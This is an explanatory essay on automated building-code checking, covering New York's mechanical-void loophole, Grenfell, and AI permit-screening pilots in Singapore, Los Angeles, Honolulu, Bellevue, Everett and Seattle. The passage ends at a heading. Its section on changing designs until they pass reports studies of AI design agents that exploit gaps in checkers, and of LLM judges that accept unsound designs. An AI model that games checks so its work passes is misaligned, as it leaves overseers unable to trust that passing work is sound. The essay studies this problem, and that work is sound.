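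New York's Zoning Resolution limits how much floor area a developer can build on a site. Floors that hold mechanical equipment don't count toward the limit, because buildings need them, and until 2019 their height was not limited. Suppose a site allows 300,000 square feet, enough for 30 storeys of 10,000 square feet each. Under the old rule, the developer could insert a nearly empty "mechanical" floor 150 feet tall beneath the top 20 storeys, raising their apartments by 150 feet and giving them better views without using any of the allowance.

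In 2018 Mayor Bill de Blasio asked the city's planners to study the practice. It could produce towers "never anticipated by zoning", according to the New York City Department of City Planning's *Residential Tower Mechanical Voids Text Amendment*. The New York City Planning Commission (2019) reported that the planners looked at more than 700 buildings in districts where other rules generally limit height and found no excessive mechanical floors. They also assessed more than 80 new residential buildings in districts that allow towers without an explicit height limit. Most had mechanical floors of 10 to 25 feet at regular places, but seven towers, some still only proposed, had mechanical spaces totaling about 80 to 190 feet.

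These figures support the third step of the argument, but they also show that developers exploited the exclusion only where no overlapping rule prevented it. Even there, some towers had to keep 55% of their floor area below 150 feet. Their empty floors often began just above that height, so the design met both rules and still raised as many apartments as possible.

Our Town's *City cracks down on building voids*, a local news report, describes a tower by the developer Extell with mechanical floors 20, 64, 64 and 48 feet high, which together made up more than a quarter of its height. BloombergQuint's *New York to Developers* reported that critics also objected on safety grounds, because firefighters and medical crews would have to travel much further than one would expect from the floor numbers.

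Nobody had deceived the city's officials. An industry association told the Commission that the Department of Buildings and the appeals board had repeatedly confirmed that such towers complied, and the planning department had acknowledged in 2017 that the text did not explicitly regulate the height of mechanical space. The Commission accepted that earlier interpretations had not prohibited the seven examples, but concluded that the practice merely raised apartments artificially and was "inconsistent with the intended purpose" of the exclusion. Careful human reviewers had found that the wording allowed designs that defeated its purpose, but they could not reject those designs because the wording was legally binding.

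The City Council changed the law on 29 May 2019 (CityLand, *City Council Approves City Planning's Mechanical Voids Text Amendment*). According to the law firm Kramer Levin, mechanical floors in the affected districts count towards floor area once their combined height exceeds 25 feet. The city adds up the heights of mechanical floors within 75 feet of one another, divides the total by 25 and rounds to the nearest whole number. A 40-foot void counts as two floors (40 ÷ 25 = 1.6), and the Extell tower's 196 feet would count as eight.

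Designers can easily work around parts of the new rule, even though a program can easily apply it. Because of the rounding, a 37-foot void counts as one floor, the same as a 26-foot void, so the Manhattan Borough President asked the city to drop the rounding. A developer can also put a 25-foot void after every 75 feet or so of apartments, which leaves almost a quarter of that part of the tower uncounted. About half of the local community boards wanted the rule to cover open-air voids as well. The Commission refused because unenclosed space had never counted as floor area, and including it would have changed a basic definition in the zoning text. The New York City Department of City Planning later proposed a separate rule for the central business districts, with a 35-foot limit.

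Software might have helped the city notice the problem earlier. Since ordinary mechanical floors measured 10 to 25 feet, a program could have flagged a 64-foot one as unusual even though no rule prohibited it, much as ARCHER refers a ten-metre parking bay to a person. The reviewer would still have had to approve the tower, but the planners could have started on an amendment after the first case instead of the seventh.

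### Sound designs that break the wording

Engineers told the Commission that New York's 25-foot limit would also affect mechanical floors that need more height for their equipment. Boiler plants, water tanks, and the ducts and pipes of efficient heating and cooling systems that recover heat from exhaust air can all need more than 25 feet. Most of the professionals who gave an estimate suggested 30 to 35 feet. The Commission raised the threshold to 30 feet, but the Council adopted 25. A developer who needs a taller mechanical floor can still build one, but has to give up some apartment space.

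A fire code can't let people pay to be exempt from a rule, so codes offer other ways to depart from one. The International Building Code allows an official to approve an alternative material, design or method that complies with the intent of the code and is at least equivalent to what the code prescribes in qualities such as strength, fire resistance and safety. New Zealand's Alternative Solutions serve the same purpose, and England's functional requirements have always let designers choose how to meet them. In performance-based design, an engineer starts from the result the code requires and shows by calculation or testing that the building will achieve it.

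Suppose a code allows people to walk at most 45 metres to an exit, and the farthest seat in a new sports hall is 52 metres away. The engineer might argue that smoke will collect under the high roof and leave the floor usable for eight minutes, while everybody can get out in four. The engineer has to state the assumed size and starting point of the fire, how many people are present, how quickly they notice the alarm and how fast they walk. The reviewer must then judge whether those assumptions are cautious enough. If people take three minutes to start moving, or the fire blocks the nearest exit, most of the four-minute margin may disappear.

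A program that checks only the 45-metre limit will reject the hall. Software can repeat the engineer's smoke calculation, but it can't look up which fires the engineer should have considered, because codes rarely list them all. Much of the argument concerns people, who do not appear in a building model. According to the Inquiry, whether a wall is adequate depends partly on what kind of people occupy the building, how they would learn of a fire, how they would escape and what access the fire service has.

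If the city accepts the engineer's argument, the program should at least record the result for that route as "alternative approved", together with the conditions the argument relied on, such as the roof height and the number of seats. It can then reopen the question if a later version of the design lowers the ceiling, a change that a simple override would hide.

Performance tests have the same weakness as prescriptive limits, because their pass marks are also proxies for a purpose. The full-scale test for external walls applied to a complete wall system, and the Inquiry found that many people in the industry failed to realise that it provided no evidence about the individual components. Many also wrongly believed that a building whose wall system had passed would inevitably satisfy B4(1). Nobody appears to have asked whether the flame spread that the pass mark allowed was compatible with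 telling residents to stay in their flats. In 2014 the Building Control Alliance suggested that, instead of testing a wall, a testing body could give an opinion, based on earlier tests, on whether it would pass, which made the evidence even less directly related to the actual building.

### Changing a design until it passes

In New York, people found the gap by reading the rules. A program that tries thousands of variations against a checker can find one without reading them, because it keeps whatever the checker accepts. Suppose that one in 200 candidate designs is sound and passes, and that the checker wrongly accepts one in 50 of the unsound ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, it accepts 50 sound designs and 199 unsound ones, so four out of five accepted designs are unsound. The same checker would look excellent on designs from competent engineers, because most of those are sound before they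 are checked.

*Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a building design can pass every check and still defeat the purpose of the code. Its agent, PE-Loop, designs a building's structural frame. Physics software calculates how the frame responds to gravity, wind and earthquake loads and compares the results with code limits. The agent searches for the thinnest columns that pass. If even the thickest ones fail, an LLM picks another change, such as adding a concrete core or a wall, but only the physics software can accept a design.

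The team then ran three tests that the agent had never designed against. Two simulated the building in a recorded earthquake and in gusting wind. The third checked a clause in the Chinese codes that requires a beam's clear span to be at least four times its depth. The table shows the results for 130 buildings, each designed three times with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Test | Designs that passed |
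|---|---|
| Checks used during design | 91.3% |
| Simulated earthquake | 60.8% |
| Simulated wind | 70.0% |
| Beam proportions | 46.4% |
| All of these | 35.6% |

Of the 356 designs that satisfied the checks used during design, 217 (61%) failed at least one of the other checks. The beams failed because the agent tried thicker columns before any other change, and its template made the beams deeper in proportion. With columns 6 metres apart, a column 1.40 metres wide gives a span of 4.60 metres and a beam depth of 1.12 metres, a span-to-depth ratio of 4.1. With a column 1.45 metres wide, the ratio falls to 3.9 and the beam breaks the clause. The search made the columns thicker because that was the only change the checks used during design did not limit, not because the LLM planned to evade any check.

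This was a failure of coverage, because the clause existed but the checker did not test it. When Jiang and colleagues added the clause to the search, the share of designs that passed the original checks fell from 91.3% to 61.5%, because the agent could no longer rely on very thick columns. The share that passed everything rose from 35.6% to 45.4%, and the average design used about 10% less concrete. General-purpose agents such as Codex and Claude Code had the same problem. On a separate set of 59 buildings, 43% to 72% of each system's otherwise acceptable designs broke the clause.

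The earthquake failures are closer to a conflict between the code's wording and its purpose. During design, the software used a simplified calculation that represents an earthquake mainly as steady sideways forces. The later simulation applied the same limit on how far one floor may shift relative to the next, and many designs that had met the limit now exceeded it. China's seismic code requires such a simulation for buildings above 60 to 100 metres, depending on the expected shaking and the ground, so its drafters evidently did not trust the simplified method for every building. Even when the search included the beam clause, about a quarter of the designs that passed it failed a simulation.

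The problem is much worse when the checker is unreliable. Jiang and colleagues replaced the physics software with an LLM that judged each design from its description, and repeated the experiment on 60 of the harder buildings. The LLM accepted 89 of 180 designs, and 52 of those (58%) were false passes. A stronger LLM did about as badly, with 57%. The experiment doesn't show how many of these errors came from poor judgement alone and how many from the search finding designs that the LLM happened to accept.

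Redesigning against a checker is often what an engineer should do. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework ...*, gave an LLM a list of each design's violations and let it try up to ten repairs, then refined the designs that passed. On 44 simple beams, trusses and frames, compliance rose from 56.8% to 98.6%. Each design's smallest safety factor, the ratio of capacity to load, fell on average from about 10.4 to 6.7, and the designs used 5.8% less material. Luo and colleagues think the loop trimmed waste from oversized parts, which seems right, since 6.7 is still a large margin. But a loop that cuts waste will also remove any margin the checks do not require, including one that an engineer left for a reason outside the code. About six of the 440 runs ended without a compliant design, and the system marked them as failures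 for an engineer to examine.

Both experiments used computer models of schematic designs and involved no builders or permit offices. Jiang and colleagues' later simulations relied on the same physical model as the original checks, so they would miss any error in that model. There is little direct evidence on how often working designers tune real projects to a checker, but they have the opportunity. If a program rejects a restaurant because it has only one exit, the designer can add an exit or relabel the room as storage, and either change may produce a pass.

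A city has to make its code public, but it can check a requirement with a second method that applicants have not been able to practise on, such as a different analysis program. It can also log pre-screening runs. A design that passed on its three-hundredth attempt, after changes only to room labels, deserves a closer look than one that passed on its third.

### The case for keeping to the letter

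The strongest reply is that people need to know the rules before they build. New York's developers had based their plans and investments on the published text and official rulings about it. A power to reject towers for violating the spirit of the zoning rules would have made even the precise clauses as unpredictable as the vague ones.

The Grenfell case supports this reply. Lawyers for one group of the bereaved, survivors and residents argued that the guidance, read in light of B4(1), already required every part of a high wall to be of limited combustibility, which would have ruled out the panels. A building control expert agreed, and the Building Control Alliance's 2014 note gave this reading some support. The Inquiry rejected it because the text applied the phrase "limited combustibility" only to insulation, and supporters of the wider reading gave no reason for it beyond the purpose it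 would serve. Since specialists disagreed about this even after the fire, ordinary reviewers would probably not have agreed before it.

But a clear rule protects people only if somebody corrects it when buildings change. New York took about a year and a half to correct its rule, from public concern in late 2017 to the vote in May 2019, and the delay allowed some unwelcome towers. The fire guidance went uncorrected for years after experts published warnings. In 2018, after the fire, the government also adopted a clear rule, a ban on combustible materials in the external walls of new high-rise homes in England. The Inquiry wants the guidance drafted conservatively and revised at least once a year, so that people who follow it can be highly confident of meeting the law.

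For risks to life, it makes sense to keep the functional requirement in force alongside the limits, as England does. When a design meets every limit but is unlike the buildings the limits were written for, a reviewer could ask the engineer for evidence, such as a test of the whole wall or a second structural analysis, and give reasons for the request, rather than reject the design on instinct. This would be slower and less predictable than checking the limits alone, and reviewers would need enough expertise to judge the evidence.

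## Where are automated checks in use, and what do they decide?

A reviewer can ask for such evidence only where a person still makes the decision. Software can advise applicants before they apply, help reviewers during plan review, or determine whether a permit is issued. Singapore and the North American cities that have recently adopted AI tools use software in the first two ways, and their officials still decide whether to issue permits.

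| Place | What the software looks for | What the applicant supplies | Published measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Faulty files, missing data, breaches of selected rules | A building model | None by May 2026, when the checker had no release date |
| Los Angeles County | Breaches of zoning rules and some safety rules | Drawings as PDF files | Numbers of users and plans |
| Honolulu | Missing information, breaches of local codes | A permit application | Review cycles, corrections and days |
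| Bellevue | Missing documents | Plans and supporting documents | A replay of old permits |
| Everett | Missing information, some non-compliance | Application documents | Targets, but no results yet |

### Singapore

Singapore once ran a checker called e-PlanCheck and is now building a new one as part of CORENET X, an online system through which applicants submit one coordinated design to all the agencies that regulate building. Applicants previously had to prepare different sets of plans for different agencies, according to the Building and Construction Authority's *Technological Enablers*.

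The CORENET X code of practice (2025) describes three stages, called gateways, at which a design must satisfy several agencies at once to receive one joint approval. An applicant can ask an agency to waive a requirement, or take the case to a coordinating committee if two agencies' rules conflict. Such a committee could settle a problem like that of the American pavement ramp that had to be both flush with the road and raised by half an inch.

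Applicants submit their models in IFC+SG, a version of the IFC format with extra data that Singapore's rules refer to. FORNAX once added such information inside the checking software, but designers now have to put it in the file. The model does not have to look realistic, so a designer can draw a tree as a lollipop as long as the object includes the tree's girth, height and status. This saves a lot of drawing, but a check on the tree's girth can then use only the number that somebody typed.

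CORENET X's *Model Checker* describes three kinds of check. The first catches invalid files, such as corrupted ones or those in outdated versions of IFC. The second looks for missing properties and misaligned models from different disciplines. The third compares the design with selected requirements, and can find too little headroom or undersized bicycle parking. BCA says the checker is meant for straightforward rules about shape and space. In an overview, the Singapore government promised checks against the requirements of seven agencies, but the first version will contain only selected clauses. As of May 2026, the government had not announced a beta release date.

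The checker advises the professional who submits the design and is a supplementary tool, according to CORENET X. The agencies then examine the model together. Software will also help the agencies by listing the differences between an amended model and the approved one. This would be useful in a case like the sports hall if a later version of the design lowered the roof.

The check of the file itself comes closest to a binding result, because the system can't process a corrupted model. It is safe to let a program reject files this way because it doesn't assess the building.

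Singapore's water agency launched a portal that tested models against all of its prescriptive requirements and aimed to return results within 24 hours (PUB, 2020). Use was voluntary, but plans that passed every check received priority in the formal process, and the applicant had to attach the report. The agency told designers to consult it if their sites made compliance difficult. The result affected how soon an official looked at the plans, but the official still decided whether to approve them. The priority also gave designers an incentive to adjust a model until it passed.

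Good building models are still hard to get. CORENET X's *Essential Points for Model Quality* warns that model defects frequently cause failed compliance checks, after which the agencies order corrections. Typical defects are missing components, objects of the wrong type and incomplete properties. A check that fails for these reasons may have nothing to do with the building itself.

In a circular of 23 July 2026, the government also replaced its timetable for making the system compulsory. The earlier timetable, in BCA's *Circular for Updates to CORENET X Implementation Plan*, scheduled it for new projects with a floor area of at least 30,000 square metres from October 2025, all other new projects from October 2026 and ongoing projects from October 2027.

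### Los Angeles after the fires

In July 2025, LA County (2025) invited people who had lost single-family homes in that year's Eaton and Palisades fires to try Archistar's AI checking tool, eCheck. The pilot covered Altadena and Sunset Mesa. Residents looked up their address, uploaded architectural drawings as PDF files and stated whether they were rebuilding the same house or a different one.

Results could take up to 10 business days, which is slow for software and may mean that people were checking the output before releasing it. LA County slides from 2026 include the question of how the county checks the program for accuracy, so staff were at least aware that its accuracy needed checking.

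The slides also list things the tool can check, including smoke alarms, minimum room sizes, stairs, glazing, ventilation and the extra rules for areas at very high risk of fire. It can't yet check structural plans and calculations, energy documents, or mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans, so a house could pass every check and still have beams that are too weak. The applicant receives a report and supplies a link to it, so both the applicant and the reviewer can use the result. LA County now calls the tool PreCheck, and its web page describes the tool only as a check of site plans against zoning. Homeowners could reasonably expect different things from a pass, depending on whether they read that page or saw the slides.

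In its own account of the project, Archistar promises to "dramatically accelerate permit approvals". The county's public dashboard counts registered users and submitted plans, but it doesn't show how often the tool was wrong or whether applicants got their permits sooner.

The City of Los Angeles, a separate authority from the county, ran its own beta test of eCheck for rebuilding in Pacific Palisades. The city's announcement, *City Launches Beta Testing of AI Tool to Further Expedite Palisades Rebuilding*, invited homeowners, architects and builders to submit plans that would help train the model. eCheck reviews plans before the formal application. In July 2026, the city's building department, LADBS (2026), announced that it would ask companies to bid for an AI assistant to streamline its own work before plan check.

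### Honolulu and Denver

Honolulu, which has published more results than most cities, uses CivCheck, a tool that compares permit applications with local codes, flags missing information and guides applicants through corrections. *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*, a 2026 news report by Sequeira, gives figures from the city and the vendor. For buildings with one or two homes, the average number of review cycles fell from 3.4 to 1.4. In each cycle, a planner examines the application, sends it back and reviews the corrected version. Applications that went through CivCheck needed an average of 7.7 corrections, compared with 23.5 for the others, and average permitting time fell from 73 days to 32.5.

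Some of this large improvement is probably real, because an applicant who learns about a missing drawing before applying doesn't have to wait for a planner to find it. But careful applicants may be more willing to run an extra check, which could explain part of the difference between applications with and without CivCheck. Some corrections may also have moved from review to pre-screening, where they don't count as review corrections. Corrections would also fall if planners looked less closely at applications that had already passed through the software.

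CivCheck was part of an overhaul that also replaced Honolulu's old permit system with a new platform, HNL Build. The news site Honolulu Civil Beat found that the median wait for a new building permit fell by 40%, to 2.5 months, from August to April compared with the same months a year earlier. That figure comes from journalists rather than the city or the vendor, but it doesn't separate the effect of CivCheck from that of the other changes. Soon after HNL Build launched, more than 150 employees, about half the staff, answered an anonymous survey. Almost all the comments were negative, and many people wanted the old system back.

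In March 2026, Denver's city council approved about $4.6 million over five years for an AI plan review platform. A city official said that only about 37% of applications are accepted in the first round, and that the city wants to raise this to 80%. Flor Alvidrez, the only council member to vote against the contract, was worried about inaccuracy. She said local architects and developers doubted that AI was ready for complicated zoning rules and unusual sites. To find out whether the tool is accurate, the city will have to measure wrong results as well as first-round acceptance, because a tool that overlooked problems could also raise the acceptance rate.

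### Bellevue and Everett

Two cities near Seattle use tools from the startup Govstream.ai that focus on incomplete applications, a problem that arises earlier in the permit process. In Bellevue, staff were the first users. According to the City of Bellevue's *Transforming Bellevue's Permitting System* (2026), nearly 200 employees have two AI assistants that draft answers to questions about permits, with citations to the city's code. An employee reviews each answer before sending it.

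Reports on Bellevue's AI-assisted permitting show how easily a goal can be reported as a result. In June 2026, a builders' association reported that the city had seen a 30% reduction in routine inquiries (MBAKS's *Bellevue Reports Early Success with AI-Assisted Permitting* (2026)), but the same article lists a 30% cut in the inquiry workload among the city's goals. In August the city wrote that it was on a "strong path" towards a 30% reduction in the time that inquiries take. Staff estimated that the tools had saved them 152 hours in one month. That is about 9% of the total workload, which the association's article puts at roughly 20,000 hours a year, or about 1,670 a month.

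The next tool helps applicants complete their forms and tells them which documents are missing. In its headline figure, listed under early results, Bellevue reports that complete first submissions rose from 22% "before Govstream.ai to 67% today". The 67% is an estimate. The company ran 276 building permits from 2025, for new houses and major additions, through the software and estimated how many would have been complete with its help. This assumes in effect that applicants would have followed the advice. A pilot with local developers is under way and should give a better figure.

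The software correctly identified 96% of the required documents in the replay. That is much higher than 67%, but an application is complete only if nothing is missing. If each application needed ten documents, and the software had a 96% chance of identifying each one independently, it would get the whole list right for 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, of applications.

Bellevue also ran the test on 265 tree-removal permits, where the share of complete applications rose from 40% to 76% after three rounds of tuning. The city doesn't mention a separate set of permits for the final test, and if the company tuned the software on the same permits it used for scoring, both results will be too high. Even accurate results would cover only paperwork, since an application with every required document can still describe a house that breaks the code.

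Everett planned its testing of the software more carefully. The City of Everett's *Govstream Service Agreement* (2026) is worth $460,000 and runs until July 2028. Before wider use, Govstream has to run about 100 test applications and give the city a written scorecard. About 30 of the applications are complete and comply with the code, so any flag on them is a false alarm. About 30 lack critical information, and another 30 or so are non-compliant or incomplete.

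Cities buying such tools would do well to copy this test, because it checks for both missed problems and false alarms. But the sample is small. A tool that misses one in 20 non-compliant or incomplete applications would still have about a 21% chance of catching all 30 in that group (0.95³⁰). The vendor also runs the test itself, and grouping non-compliant applications with incomplete ones could hide a weakness in finding actual violations unless the scorecard reports them separately.

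The contract's numerical targets also concern workload: at least 50% fewer resubmissions, at least 30% fewer inquiries for staff to handle, and a complete first application from at least 65% of the applicants who follow the guidance. None limits how many violations the software may miss. Everett is now expanding the pilot, according to Seattle DJC's *Everett expands AI tech test to speed housing permits*.

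### Why most tools stop before the permit

Pre-screening addresses a large part of the delay. In Bellevue's sample, 78% of applications lacked at least one required document, and each incomplete application adds two to four weeks before technical review can begin. Software can save that time by checking the submitted files against a checklist, which is much easier than measuring an escape route. After its own trial of CivCheck, the City of Seattle judged the tool's checks accurate but recommended a further pilot only for completeness checks, where it expected the larger benefit.

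Mistakes also matter less at this stage. If the software wrongly flags a stair, the applicant can explain the error to a reviewer, and if it wrongly passes one, the reviewer may still notice. If the check were binding, the first mistake would block a lawful building, and the second would allow a noncompliant stair to be built.

Most tools also cover too few of the requirements to replace a review. Los Angeles County's checks don't cover structure or wiring, so a city can't issue a permit for a house based on them alone. In principle, it could make the checks binding for stairs and room sizes and have a person review the rest, but it would then have to trust the software to read a PDF drawing correctly without anyone looking at it.

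Dawn Takeuchi Apuna, who directs Honolulu's permitting department, told Sequeira that AI doesn't necessarily catch the grey areas of a project, such as a proposal that meets the basic requirements on a site with unusual conditions. Singapore allows waivers for a similar reason. The argument for human judgement is weaker for routine houses on ordinary plots, where a reviewer may exercise very little of it.

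Automated checks have a limited role partly because of the people involved. Before Honolulu agreed to work with CivCheck, officials made sure the vendor understood that they did not want to replace staff. The vendor also has an interest in a limited role. Cyrus Symoom, co-chief executive of Clariti, which bought CivCheck, calls the tool a fact-checker and says it is up to the planner to vet the information if there is a mistake.

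In the last phase of Bellevue's plan, AI would help screen new applications and route the straightforward ones more quickly. Reviewers would still make the decisions, but the software would influence which applications they examined closely. A building that the software wrongly classed as straightforward might get less attention than it needed.

### Will the new programmes last longer than the old ones?

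Earlier systems struggled because their rules were expensive to keep up to date, users could not see those rules, and good building models were scarce. These problems had little to do with how intelligent the software was.

Keeping automated checks up to date still takes a lot of work. Singapore published five editions of its CORENET X code of practice between September 2023 and December 2025. That document covers only how to prepare submissions, and the building rules change as well. An LLM can process a new edition of a code without anyone rewriting a program, but someone still has to test whether it interprets the new clauses correctly. Bellevue's staff keep refining the rules in their tool. A city that subscribes to a tool pays the vendor to do part of this work and depends on the vendor to continue it.

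Hidden rules are now an issue in contracting. Vincent Scipione, the chief information officer of Syracuse, New York, told Sequeira that the city would ask bidders who owns the data and what the algorithms would handle. Those questions are sensible, but seeing how an algorithm interprets each clause, as Singapore's old clause documents allowed, is more useful than knowing what it handles.

Singapore responded to the shortage of building models by deciding to make model-based submission compulsory, although its CORENET X platform can also accept other kinds of submission. Its agencies now have to deal with defective models. Los Angeles instead accepts the PDF drawings that people already have, so almost anyone can take part, but the software can misread the drawings. Most American cities will probably follow Los Angeles, because a homeowner rebuilding one house is unlikely to pay for a detailed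 model.

More money is available than some of the earlier projects had. A federal housing law enacted in 2026 provides $200 million a year for local efforts to speed up permits, and the US housing department is offering grants of up to $3 million for automated building code systems. The American Planning Association has counted more than 70 state and local uses of AI in planning, 13 of them for zoning and development. CivCheck's owner says it works with more than 20 cities, at stages from pilots to full use.

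Cities hope that faster permits will produce more housing. Sequeira cites an August 2026 paper in the *Journal of Urban Economics* on apartment projects that Los Angeles permitted from 2010 to 2022. By its estimate, cutting approval times by 25% could have raised the rate of housing production by almost 24%, both because projects would have finished sooner and because more developers would have started one. But that estimate is for apartments, while the tools in Bellevue and Los Angeles County mainly handle single-family houses, and Honolulu's best figures are for one- and two-family houses. Takeuchi Apuna also estimates that applicants account for at least half of the delay, and software can shorten that half only if they act on its results.

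## How often are the checks wrong?

Honolulu and Bellevue have published figures mainly on how their tools affect workload and permit times. Seattle also measured how often its tool and its plan reviewers disagreed, and published the results in June 2026. Judging those results requires knowing roughly how often people get the same checks wrong, and the evidence on that is weaker than the commonly quoted figures suggest.

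### Thirteen reviews of one store

Fiatech, a construction technology consortium, ran a trial called AutoCodes with the International Code Council. The first phase ended in January 2012. The organisers wanted to measure ordinary plan review and then run software on the same design, a prototype Target store. *Making the Case for Automated BIM Review*, an article in the construction trade magazine ENR, reports that they submitted the store's 137 sheets of drawings to code officials in 13 jurisdictions, including Philadelphia, Houston and San Jose. State officials from New Jersey and New York also took part.

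The officials had to check only exits and access for disabled people, which are covered in chapters 10 and 11 of the 2009 International Building Code, according to the International Code Council's *Code Council, Fiatech Partner to Complete First Phase* (2012). Most of the rules concern clearances and other measurements, so the organisers expected the reviews to differ only slightly. One jurisdiction raised a single issue, another raised 43, and the rest were spread in between. The organisers dropped several planned rounds of adjustments to the software's rules while they worked out what had happened. The International Code Council lists "Review inconsistency is the norm, not the exception" among the findings.

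The gap between 1 and 43 doesn't mean that one office missed 42 violations. One reviewer may write a comment for each door, while another writes one comment for all of them. Some of the 43 issues may have been mistaken. Bill Gould, a member of the project committee, told ENR that the team did not really know what the officials had checked. The office with one issue may have examined every exit and been satisfied, or it may have looked at only a few sheets. To find out which office was most accurate, the team would have needed an agreed list of the store's real violations.

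ENR's *Minutes, Not Hours* reports that the program Solibri found a ramp that was too short, which all the manual reviewers had overlooked. The software took about a minute, compared with four or five hours for a typical manual check. It also wrongly rejected a mechanical room, because nobody had labelled the room as mechanical in the model and the program applied the rules for public spaces. The team could trace this error because the program logged everything it examined. The program flagged many other places as needing more information, often because a room had no classification.

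Gould worked for Avolve Software, which supplied a plan review system to the trial, so he had a commercial interest in the comparison. The one-minute figure also leaves out the work of preparing the rules. In the second phase, experts from the Code Council reviewed the rules with Solibri's staff to see whether each check ran properly and matched the code's intent. Solibri's *The Autocodes project continues to generate momentum* calls this review "tedious and time consuming". Covering chapters 10 and 11 in full also meant dealing with parts of six other chapters they refer to.

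### Where the 29% figure comes from

Zhang and El-Gohary cite a 2012 Fiatech study as showing that "about 29% of the manual checking has errors and inconsistencies". *Generalized Adaptive Framework for Computerizing the Building Design Review Process* lists a Fiatech publication from that year in its references, the final report on the first phase of AutoCodes, so the figure probably comes from the 13 reviews of the Target store. Zhang and El-Gohary don't explain how it was measured, and neither the Code Council's summary nor ENR's articles mention it.

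The 29% could be the share of officials' comments that were wrong or the share of code sections on which the offices disagreed. Inconsistency is also different from error. If two reviewers disagree about whether a ramp complies, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If both wrongly accept it, their error produces no inconsistency.

The figure is evidence that reviewers disagreed a good deal about one building under two chapters of one code. It isn't the human error rate for plan review, so a vendor couldn't meaningfully compare it with a tool's error rate. Warren's *Parametric Modelling in Construction* (2019) cites AutoCodes more cautiously, to support the point that even experienced professionals are inconsistent. It also cites a 2016 experiment in which reviewers working from drawings found only a small fraction of the errors.

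### Seattle's test on missing documents

Seattle tested CivCheck, the tool that Honolulu uses, on applications for small residential projects such as single-family homes and townhouses. CivCheck uses AI to convert the plans and other files into structured data, then runs fixed checks on that data. The company's employees set up the checks and loaded the applications, and city staff looked at the results. The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* notes that the group chose checks it thought software could assess, so the scores do not cover the whole code.

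The intake test used 29 applications that had already passed intake, when staff look for missing or incomplete documents. Staff had recorded 90 reasons for sending these applications back. CivCheck ran 34 checks on the original files, such as whether the applicant had supplied a geotechnical report and whether the site plan showed a scale and a north arrow.

| Reasons for rejection | Number |
|---|---|
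| Recorded by city staff | 90 |
| Within the scope of CivCheck's 34 checks | 55 |
| Found by CivCheck | 48 |
| Within scope but missed | 7 |

CivCheck found 87% of the reasons that its checks covered (48 of 55) and 53% of all the reasons (48 of 90). The 87% figure is the better guide to how well the checks worked, but an applicant who fixed everything CivCheck found would, on average, still have had almost half of the original problems. The sample is also small, so even if the 55 reasons were independent of one another, the true rate for covered problems could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 94%.

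CivCheck also flagged four applications for lacking a topographic survey, which maps the height and slope of the land. The city normally requires a survey in such cases, but its staff had used their discretion to waive it for all four. One site had steep slopes, but the work was entirely inside an existing basement. The staff member consulted the geotechnical team, who agreed that the slopes did not matter.

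CivCheck applied the usual requirement correctly in these four cases, but people decided differently, so whether the flags count as errors depends on whether the standard is the requirement or those decisions. If they count as false alarms, 48 of its 52 flags were right, or 92%. The city suggests further tuning, and perhaps letting applications proceed when they pass most of the checks. But if CivCheck stopped asking for surveys when the work is in a basement, nobody would consult the geotechnical team about a basement that does affect a slope. Marking such cases for a manual check would keep that step.

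The City of Seattle's *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?* (2026) summarizes the findings as "87% accurate" for completeness checks and 92% for design checks. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the design checks did better. The 87% is the share of problems that CivCheck found. The 92% is the share of all design checks, including the many with nothing wrong, on which CivCheck and the reviewers agreed.

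### Seattle's test on building designs

For the second test, the city used 57 applications that were still in plan review and set up 67 checks on the design itself. Twenty concerned zoning, such as building height and yard size. The others covered subjects such as smoke alarms, fire separation, stairs, and safety glass. Reviewers did their normal review and then looked at the results in CivCheck's interface, where they could mark a requirement as approved or as needing correction, and send feedback if CivCheck was wrong or unclear.

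This produced 1,262 checks, about 22 for each application. Running all 67 checks on all 57 applications would have produced 3,819. The city does not explain the difference, but some rules presumably did not apply to every application, such as garage door rules for houses without garages.

The city then compared CivCheck's results with the reviewers' final decisions. It published percentages, from which the numbers in the last column follow.

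| CivCheck's result | Reviewer's decision | Share of checks | Number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reviewer's | Same as CivCheck's | 91.7% | 1,157 |
| Pass | Correction needed (false pass) | 6.4% | 81 |
| Fail | Approved (false alarm) | 1.9% | 24 |

False passes outnumbered false alarms by more than three to one. On average, each application had 1.4 false passes and fewer than 0.5 false alarms. That balance is defensible only because CivCheck is a pre-screening tool.

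Applicants may still mind the false alarms. One architect the city interviewed worried that the tool would report missing evidence for projects that plainly comply, since architects don't copy the whole code onto their drawings. The city held these interviews using a prototype that didn't run the AI or show the design checks, so the comments reflect expectations, not experience with real false alarms.

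The city calls the 6.4% a "false positive rate". Statisticians normally calculate an error rate for violations by dividing by the number of violations, but the city divided by the total number of checks. Someone who reads the 6.4% in the usual way will think CivCheck missed about one violation in 16.

### Why 92% agreement is not the share of violations caught

The city has not published how many violations the reviewers found, so the share that CivCheck caught can't be calculated. The totals in the first column below are therefore invented. Only the 81 false passes, the 24 false alarms and the 1,262 checks come from the trial. The last column shows how often a program that passed everything would have agreed with the reviewers.

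| Assumed number of violations | Caught by CivCheck | Share caught | CivCheck's agreement | Agreement if a program passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 69 | 46% | 91.7% | 88% |
| 250 | 169 | 68% | 91.7% | 80% |
| 400 | 319 | 80% | 91.7% | 68% |

CivCheck agreed with the reviewers on 91.7% of checks, but the share of violations it caught depends on how many there were. If there were 105, a program that passed everything would have agreed with the reviewers just as often. If there were 150, CivCheck missed more than half of them, and its agreement was still high because most checks were on items with nothing wrong. If there were 400, it caught four out of five. It caught 92% only if there were about 1,000, which would mean that about four in every five checks found something wrong.

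The missing total can't be worked out from the report's appendix of common errors. The appendix's percentages imply that it covers only about 12 applications for zoning and 18 for structural and other safety rules, while the test had 57. Nine of the roughly 12 zoning applications broke the limit on how much of the lot a building may cover, and eight of the roughly 18 others had problems with smoke alarms.

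A missing smoke alarm and a garage entrance that is slightly too wide each count as one error in the agreement figure. The city has not published which rules produced the 81 false passes, so an outsider can't tell whether CivCheck tended to miss minor problems or dangerous ones. The city could show which by publishing, for each rule, how many corrections reviewers required and how many CivCheck found.

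### Silence, and the reviewers as the standard

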